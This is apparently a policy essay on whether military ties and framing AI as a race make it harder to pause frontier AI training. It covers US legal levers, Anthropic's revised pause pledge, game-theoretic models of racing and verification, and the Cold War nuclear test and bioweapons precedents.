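The government can also make a developer stop, as the Commerce Department did in June 2026 with its export order against two Anthropic models. The Defense Production Act might give it other ways to do so. CSET's *A DPA for the 21st Century* describes the act as a means of national mobilization that goes well beyond military equipment, and says its application to AI "can be substantial".

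The allocation power covers facilities as well as goods. A president who believed that a training run endangered the country could try to assign the data center's capacity to other work. Nobody appears to have tried this, and a developer would raise many of the same objections about stretching an old law. But stopping a training run does not obviously require stretching the law further than compelling one does.

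Title VII of the act contains two milder powers that could help with a pause. One lets the government collect information from industry, and was the basis for Biden's reporting rule on large training runs. The other lets the government set up voluntary agreements among companies, which can give them a defense under antitrust law. Developers that wanted to slow down together could ask for such an agreement, and it might meet part of Anthropic's request for a "lawful" way to coordinate the pace of AI. This would work only if the companies wanted a pause and the government sponsored the agreement.

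On the public record, the government has once forced a frontier developer to stop deploying a model and has never forced one to train or release a model. This is evidence against the idea that legal leverage only pushes developers to go faster, but one case doesn't establish a pattern. The officials who acted in June were reportedly afraid of what China might do with Anthropic's models, not of developing them too quickly, so they might not act the same way if the danger were loss of control.

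### Staff and secrecy

Defense work also creates personal ties between AI developers and the government. Several former Pentagon officials have joined OpenAI or its board, and Kevin Weil of OpenAI joined the Army Reserve part-time. Tarun Chhabra worked on Biden's National Security Council before he joined Anthropic. The Defense Production Act provides for a volunteer pool of executives whom the government can call into service, though it is unclear whether any AI executives belong to such a pool.

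People who move between the Pentagon and AI developers, or hope to, could make a pause less likely without anyone giving an order. An executive who used to work at the Pentagon may share its view that delay is dangerous, and a young engineer may hope to work there one day. Breaking Defense quotes an official describing staff who were with companies "live right now", testing autonomy tools and giving feedback, although those companies may not be frontier developers.

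The same people could also help a company stop, because generals may trust a warning from someone they know. There is no public case of a former official, or an engineer working with the military, blocking or shortening a pause. OpenAI has the best-documented links, and it paused training more extensively than any other developer in 2026. That does not prove the links helped, since OpenAI's agents had also caused the summer's most serious known incident, which could explain the pauses.

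Secrecy makes it harder for a developer to judge whether to stop. An executive with a security clearance may know of a foreign program that is a reason to continue, or of a military accident that is a reason to stop, and be unable to tell a colleague who has no clearance. The board would then have to rely partly on the executive's word when deciding on a pause. Staff without clearances would also know less about work they might object to.

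Outsiders can see even less. USAspending.gov omits other transaction agreements, so the only Anthropic contract Harris and Cho found there was a State Department award of $18,960. If the Pentagon had used a classified meeting to object to a pause, the public would probably not know.

Despite the secrecy, many Anthropic employees had by the summer of 2026 signed the letter calling for more coordination on the pace of AI, about two years after the company first put its models on classified networks. Anthropic was by then in open conflict with the Pentagon, which may have made it easier for them to speak. Nobody has published evidence on whether staff at the other developers felt as free to do so.

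### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

A written promise to pause could protect a company from these pressures, since executives could point to a rule they had already adopted. Anthropic had such a promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy but removed it in a rewrite that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

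Anthropic's main reason was that a pause by one company might not make anyone safer. If it stopped while less careful developers carried on, those developers would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models. It also argued that more powerful AI would need some safeguards that one company could not achieve alone. In place of the pledge, it promised to publish safety plans and regular reports on risk.

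This reasoning has some force, but the new condition makes the commitment much weaker. Frontier developers are usually close together, so few will ever be sure of a significant lead. Anthropic also judges its own position, at a time when it may have strong reasons to continue. The condition would excuse Anthropic from pausing when competition made a pause difficult, which is when a binding promise would have mattered most.

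The new policy took effect on the day Hegseth met Amodei and threatened to use the Defense Production Act. That timing is poor evidence that Anthropic dropped the pledge under military pressure, because a company would not normally rewrite a policy of this kind in a day. The Pentagon's known demands concerned limits on how it could use Claude, which are in a different policy, and Anthropic refused those demands two days later. A company trying to appease Hegseth would have had little reason to drop a promise he was not known to have asked about while keeping the limits he objected to.

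Pressure could have worked more slowly. Two administrations had told developers that American leadership in AI was a matter of national security, which may have made a pledge to stop seem less realistic. But competition between companies would be enough to explain the change, and it is the reason Anthropic gave. Anthropic has not published earlier drafts or board papers, which might show whether it discussed defense customers.

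Anthropic still suspended some training later in the year, but the suspensions were limited and the company could end them when it chose. Nobody has tested whether it would accept a long and costly pause without a rule requiring one.

### Which channels have evidence behind them

The strongest evidence is that the military depends on models it already uses. The time it took to replace Claude, and Michael's refusal to let a supplier remove its software early, show that a developer would find it hard to withdraw a model quickly. There is also good evidence that officials will threaten a developer with legal powers. However, it is doubtful that those powers cover training a new model, and the one public threat to use the Defense Production Act did not make Anthropic comply.

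The revenue figures suggest that defense contracts had not made developers financially dependent by 2026. That could change if Congress approved something close to the Pentagon's request and developers won a large part of it. The influence of former officials, the use of power and land as bargaining chips, and a link between defense work and Anthropic's revised pledge are plausible but conjectural. No public case yet shows a defense contract or legal order preventing a developer from stopping training while keeping its existing models in service.

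## Does treating AI as a race make a mutual pause harder?

A developer can stop training on its own, but an agreed pause depends on what governments believe about each other. The race framing makes an agreement harder because it increases how much governments think they would gain by coming first and lose by coming second. A pause is still possible. Inspections can make an agreement more likely, and during the Cold War the United States twice stopped work on weapons of mass destruction while the Soviet Union was still its enemy.

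### The security dilemma and securitization

States often make others less safe by trying to protect themselves. Scholars of international relations call this the security dilemma, and the political scientist Robert Jervis gave a standard definition in 1978. Suppose the United States trains a model to find flaws in its own networks. Chinese officials know that the same model could find flaws in theirs, so they speed up their own program, and American officials take this as proof that they were right to hurry. This can happen even if neither government wants a conflict.

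*Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) cites Charles Glaser's caution that making a rival less secure does harm only through the rival's response, and may deter an attack. Even allowing for that response, a state is sometimes better off arming. The security dilemma is therefore a stronger argument for restraint when both sides mainly want to be safe than when one wants to dominate.

Securitization is a theory of how a subject comes to count as a security matter. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set it out in a 1998 book. In an earlier chapter, *Securitization and Desecuritization*, Wæver compared saying "security" to making a bet or a promise, because saying the word is itself an act. An official who calls a development a security problem claims a special right to use whatever means are needed to block it.

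The claim succeeds only if an audience accepts it. *‘Securitization’ revisited*, a review of the research, points out that there may be several audiences. In 2003 Tony Blair failed to persuade the British public to support invading Iraq but won the vote in Parliament, which gave him the formal approval he needed.

Treating AI as a race for national survival makes a pause harder to negotiate because ordinary bargaining relies on trade-offs. Two governments that disagree about tariffs can each give up something and call the result a success. But a government that has told its public that national survival depends on leading in AI can't easily trade away part of that lead.

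American officials have only partly moved AI out of ordinary politics. They have acted abruptly against one developer, but under laws written years earlier for other purposes, and Trump left the testing of new models voluntary. Fear of China motivated the June 2026 order against Anthropic, so treating AI as a security matter has already produced one halt. If officials came to see loss of control over AI as the main threat, they could justify a much longer halt on security grounds too.

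### A worked example with two states

A simple game shows how beliefs about coming second affect the decision to pause. Suppose the United States and China must each choose to pause or race without knowing what the other will do. The illustrative numbers below show what each outcome is worth to the state making the choice. Only their relative sizes matter.

| | The rival pauses | The rival races |
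|---|---|---|
| **The state pauses** | 3 | 0 |
| **The state races** | 2 | 1 |

If the state thinks its rival will pause with probability p, its expected payoffs are:

- from pausing: 3p + 0 × (1 − p) = 3p
- from racing: 2p + 1 × (1 − p) = 1 + p

Pausing is at least as good as racing for a state when 3p ≥ 1 + p, or p ≥ 1/2, where p is the probability it assigns to the other state pausing. Both states prefer a mutual pause to any other outcome, but each will race if it thinks the other is more likely than not to race.

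If officials come to believe that pausing alone would be a disaster, worth −4 instead of 0, the expected payoff from pausing becomes 3p − 4(1 − p) = 7p − 4, and the state should pause only if p is at least 5/6. If they also believe that racing alone would bring lasting dominance, worth 4 instead of 2, the expected payoff from racing becomes 1 + 3p. Pausing would then require p to be at least 5/4, which is impossible because a probability cannot exceed 1.

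| What officials believe | Pausing alone | Racing alone | Probability needed to pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coming second is a setback | 0 | 2 | 1/2 |
| Coming second is a disaster | −4 | 2 | 5/6 |
| Coming second is a disaster and coming first brings dominance | −4 | 4 | None is high enough |

In the last row, both states would still be better off if both paused, getting 3 each instead of 1, yet each would race even if it were certain the other would stop. The rows assume the same technology but differ in how officials imagine the world after one side wins. Vice President JD Vance expressed the view in the lower rows when he worried that a pause could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." (quoted in Arbel and Tokson 2026, *The AI Race Isn’t Real*). An official who expected the winner to lose control of its own system would put the value of racing alone far below 4.

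Defense ties can also make a mutual pause less valuable to a state, because a military that relies on a steady supply of new models gives up more when everyone stops. If the value of a mutual pause in the original game fell from 3 to 2, a state would gain nothing by pausing even if it were certain that its rival would pause, and it would lose by pausing if it had any doubt.

Verification can reverse much of this. Suppose the payoffs are those in the last row of the table, and inspectors have a 90% chance of catching a cheating state early enough for its rival to resume. If they catch it, both states race again, which is worth 1 to each. The value of racing alone therefore falls to 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3, and the value of pausing alone rises to 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−4) = 0.5. A state should now pause if it thinks the chance that its rival will pause is about 23% or more. With a 50% chance of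 detection, that threshold rises to about 83%.

So even a badly frightened government could rationally agree to a pause if it trusted the inspectors and could restart quickly. The example leaves out that states would face this choice again every month. Repetition usually helps cooperation, because each side can later punish the other for breaking the agreement.

### Racing to the precipice

The two-state game also leaves out how carefully each side races. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that choice. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

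A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Katzke and Futerman's example in *The Manhattan Trap*, in which the United States fears Chinese superintelligence as much as losing control of its own, corresponds to e = 1.

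When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the result takes only a few steps:

1. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, so the expected gain is se/μ for each unit of safety it gives up.
2. The cut also makes a disaster more likely if the team would have won anyway. With n equally placed teams, that chance is 1/n.
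3. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, at s = μ/(en), or at complete safety if that figure is above 1.

In the model, enmity measures how bad a team thinks a rival's victory would be compared with a disaster. When two teams consider the two equally bad (full enmity) and capability matters as much as safety in deciding who wins (μ = 1), each chooses half the maximum level of safety (s = 1/2), and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. If two teams have an enmity of only 0.5, both choose complete safety and the chance of disaster falls to zero. Describing AI as a race directly increases enmity by presenting a rival's success to officials as intolerable.

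In this model, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if the two hostile teams know each other's capabilities, because a leader with a close rival cuts its precautions to stay ahead. This result may not apply to inspections under a pause, because Armstrong and colleagues were modeling a race in which nobody can agree to stop. They also note that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust an agreement needs. Inspectors could also check whether a state is training a large model, and they wouldn't have to publish how good its existing models are.

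The results depend on the strong assumptions that there is only one winner, safety always reduces speed, and every team dislikes every other equally. The model is useful for seeing the direction in which enmity and the number of competitors change the results, but its percentages are not forecasts.

### Whether AI is an arms race at all

Scharre doubted that military AI fitted the usual definition of an arms race. He applied a test from the political scientist Michael Wallace, which requires that rivalry make military spending grow abnormally fast in two or more states. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5% a year after inflation and arms-race growth above 10%. The Pentagon spent about $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal 2020, or 0.7% of its budget. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre put AI at roughly 1% of the budget and said the real contest was over which military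 could adopt the technology best.

The Pentagon's request for fiscal 2027 weakens the spending argument. AI and related command systems would take about 3.9% of the budget, and the budget itself would grow much faster than Wallace's threshold. But those systems could explain at most about 13% of the increase, most of which still needed Congress's approval. One state's request also does not show that two states are spending abnormally because of each other. Scharre's label may not last, but he did not claim that the competition was harmless. He warned that talk of an arms race could lead militaries to skimp on testing, and advised governments to avoid it.

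Arbel and Tokson, two law professors, object to the word "race" because a race has a finish line, whereas neither country would stop developing AI if the other reached some milestone first. They also argue that knowledge leaks so quickly that getting ahead can help a competitor advance too. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 without explaining its methods, but just knowing that the approach worked helped competitors decide where to put their effort. The Chinese developer DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later.

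They acknowledge that the United States has kept its lead in stealth aircraft for decades, which they attribute to factories, capital and manufacturing skill that are hard to copy. Frontier AI also needs a lot of capital and scarce chips, so it differs less from stealth aircraft than they suggest. They also accept that a lead might last if AI could improve itself, though they expect diminishing returns and hardware limits to prevent this. If they are wrong about that, coming second could be as bad as the officials in the last row of the table fear.

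Their argument about beliefs applies whether or not the two governments were racing to begin with. If each treats the other's investment as proof of a race, both will invest more, and the evidence for a race will grow.

### Race talk and safety thresholds

Khlaaf and Myers West, who had both criticized OpenAI's policy change in January 2024, argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) that talk of an arms race has already lowered the safety standard for military AI. They start from the distinction between measuring a risk and deciding how much of it to accept. Chauncey Starr, a former Manhattan Project engineer, helped develop risk analysis for nuclear power during the Cold War. He suggested an upper limit of about one death a year per 10,000 people, roughly the level people accept in daily life. He thought that experts in a democracy should measure the danger and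 let society choose the limit.

No public body has set such a limit for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that developers and AI safety organizations have set their own limits, used the contest with China to justify accepting more risk, and loosened the meanings of engineering terms. A traditional safety case is an evidence-based argument that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. The strictest standard rating in safety engineering allows a protective system to fail in no more than 0.01% of the cases where it has to act. A developer's claim that its model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe" has no comparable number behind it. General tests of a model's abilities don't make up for this, because a high score on puzzles is poor evidence that a model can safely help choose targets.

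An agreed pause needs a standard for when it should begin and end. If developers set that standard and governments relax it whenever a rival seems close, negotiators will have little to agree on.

Khlaaf and Myers West rely on documents and changes in terminology, which show that people used the race to argue for speed but not that standards would have been stricter without it. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's strategy of January 2026 is better evidence, because he called military AI a race and listed testing among the "blockers" to remove. In Scharre's example, the V-22 aircraft program ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition, which later caused a crash that killed 19 people. The pressure to hurry came from schedules and a funding deadline, so a military can skip tests even without a foreign rival.

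Starr worked out his limits during a real nuclear arms race, which complicates the argument because it suggests that rivalry does not have to lower safety standards. Khlaaf and Myers West are skeptical of the existential risks behind many calls for a pause, and their argument supports stricter limits on military use more directly than it supports a halt in training.

### What the race framing gets right

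A government that pauses alone can lose its lead. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leader and a follower that is six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and by absorbing the leader's discoveries at a rate proportional to the gap between them. At the start, about 81% of its progress comes from the leader. When the leader stops, the follower has less and less to absorb, so it takes 12 months to catch up instead of six. A leader could therefore pause briefly and stay ahead, but it would lose its lead if it paused for a year.

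In the same model, some domestic safety rules make the leader less likely to cause a catastrophe but raise the overall chance of one, because the follower catches up when both are building very capable systems. This is a serious objection to a halt ordered in one country. The model's calibration comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan presents the numbers as illustrative.

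The race framing may also accurately describe the rival. A government that wants dominance will treat another's restraint as an opportunity, however reassuring an offer to pause sounds. American officials cannot determine the rival's intentions by examining their own.

Security officials can help an agreement as well as obstruct it. They run the satellites and intelligence services that would check compliance, they know which capabilities the military could do without, and skeptical legislators are more likely to accept a limit if generals say it is acceptable. Militaries also want weapons they can trust and control. The US-China dialogue of September 2026 came about partly because both governments regard AI as important to their security, and the subject might never have reached Trump and Xi if it had been left to trade officials.

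These officials may still judge a pause by what their own department would lose. In two Cold War cases, officials like them took both sides of the argument.

### The nuclear test moratorium, 1958 to 1961

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had all stopped testing nuclear weapons by early November 1958, while their diplomats negotiated a permanent ban in Geneva. Each government had separately promised not to test as long as the others didn't, so the moratorium was close to an agreed pause, though it had no treaty or inspectors.

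Several things made the pause in nuclear testing possible. Fallout from atmospheric tests had frightened people around the world, especially after an American test in 1954 contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. All three countries had just finished large series of tests, so they lost little by stopping. Large explosions in the air were also easy to detect from abroad, and in the summer of 1958, Western and Soviet scientists had agreed that a worldwide network of monitoring stations could detect all but small underground explosions.

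The American security establishment was divided over a nuclear test ban. Edward Teller, the physicist most associated with the hydrogen bomb, campaigned against a ban, while Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical work on the first atomic bomb, argued for one. President Eisenhower could reject the advice of some weapons experts because others of equal standing disagreed.

The agreement on monitoring soon weakened. New American data suggested that underground tests were harder to identify than the scientists had thought, and the two sides could not agree on how many inspections to allow on each other's territory. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing, though it did not. France, which had never joined the moratorium, exploded its first bomb in February 1960. Relations worsened when the Soviet Union shot down an American spy plane that May, and again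 during the Berlin crisis of 1961.

On 1 September 1961 the Soviet Union began a long series of tests that it had prepared during the talks, including the largest nuclear explosion in history. The United States resumed underground testing within two weeks but did not start its own atmospheric series until the following April. In 1963 the three governments banned tests in the air, in space and under water, where each could detect violations without inspectors. Underground tests remained legal.

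The moratorium lasted almost three years in the middle of an arms race, so race framing does not always prevent a pause. But a pause in AI training would be harder to monitor. A hydrogen bomb test can be detected from across a continent, whereas a training run resembles other work in a data center. Nuclear testing also had no commercial customers, and only a few governments could do it. The Soviet preparations suggest that, with either technology, a state can keep its promise to pause for years while getting ready to break it quickly.

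### Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and limit its research to defense. He did not wait for the Soviet Union to do the same.

Defense Secretary Melvin Laird, who favored ending the program, requested the review that led to the decision, while the Joint Chiefs of Staff had reservations. The case for renunciation was largely military. Biological weapons acted slowly and depended on the weather, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Poorer countries might also learn from continued American research how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. Criticism of the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam also gave Nixon a political reason to act.

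Nixon's advisers thought the United States would lose very little by halting its biological weapons program alone, so they did not have to trust Moscow. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning biological weapons, which had no inspection system, and then secretly expanded its own program. In 1979, an accidental release of anthrax from a military site in Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people. The Russian government did not acknowledge the offensive program until 1992.

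People who favor restraint and people who fear it can both cite this history. American restraint lasted and helped produce a treaty, and the country was not harmed by stopping first. But its rival violated the treaty on a huge scale for years. If biological weapons had been as decisive as officials now expect AI to be, stopping first could have been a disaster.

The United States could give up biological weapons because it had nuclear weapons, but it has no such substitute for frontier AI. American officials want AI for intelligence, hacking, logistics and economic growth, and don't regard it as an unreliable weapon of last resort. Nixon's approach is a better precedent for narrow limits that sacrifice little military capability, such as keeping a person in charge of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

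### Verifying an agreed pause

Because a training run is hard to see from outside, inspectors would have to look at the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) examines how they could find the computers a country uses for AI, confirm that known computers are not carrying out a large training run, and check that the results of a model's safety tests are genuine. It adopts a limit on the computing power used in pretraining as a stand-in because researchers don't yet know how to define a safe model well enough for a treaty.

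A limit on pretraining would not cover reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that OpenAI and Anthropic partly suspended in 2026. Inspectors would need to count that stage too, or a state could keep improving its models without breaking the agreement.

Gan studies how long verification could sustain a pause. In the arrangement he considers, each state declares its computing power, inspectors count chips, and training takes place only in audited data centers. Both states gain from a lower risk of catastrophe, and the agreement works as long as the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either state gains.

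A pause gets harder to sustain over time because computing power keeps growing while training is on hold. Gan assumes it doubles every six months. A state that cheats late in the pause therefore reaches the frozen frontier faster, leaving the other state less time to respond. In his example, the follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 5.7 months after two years. Cooperation stops being worthwhile when the time to respond drops below 6.9 months.

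| Conditions in Gan's example | How long both states can support the pause |
|---|---|
| Basic arrangement | 18.9 months |
| Both states also carry out verified safety research | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Not at all |

None of these comes close to the five-year pause that the AI Futures Project has proposed for 2035 to 2040. Such a pause is also harder to sustain between near equals. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. These figures depend on assumed payoffs and growth rates, but it is plausible that a pause is harder to sustain when the two sides are close. States have also prepared during a pause before, as the Soviet Union did for its 1961 nuclear tests.

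An agreement could slow this clock by limiting new chips as well as training, but military demand encourages making more chips. Gan counts the financial cost of monitoring but leaves out the risk that inspectors might learn about a country's defenses. That risk would be highest where military AI runs in the same data centers that train new models.
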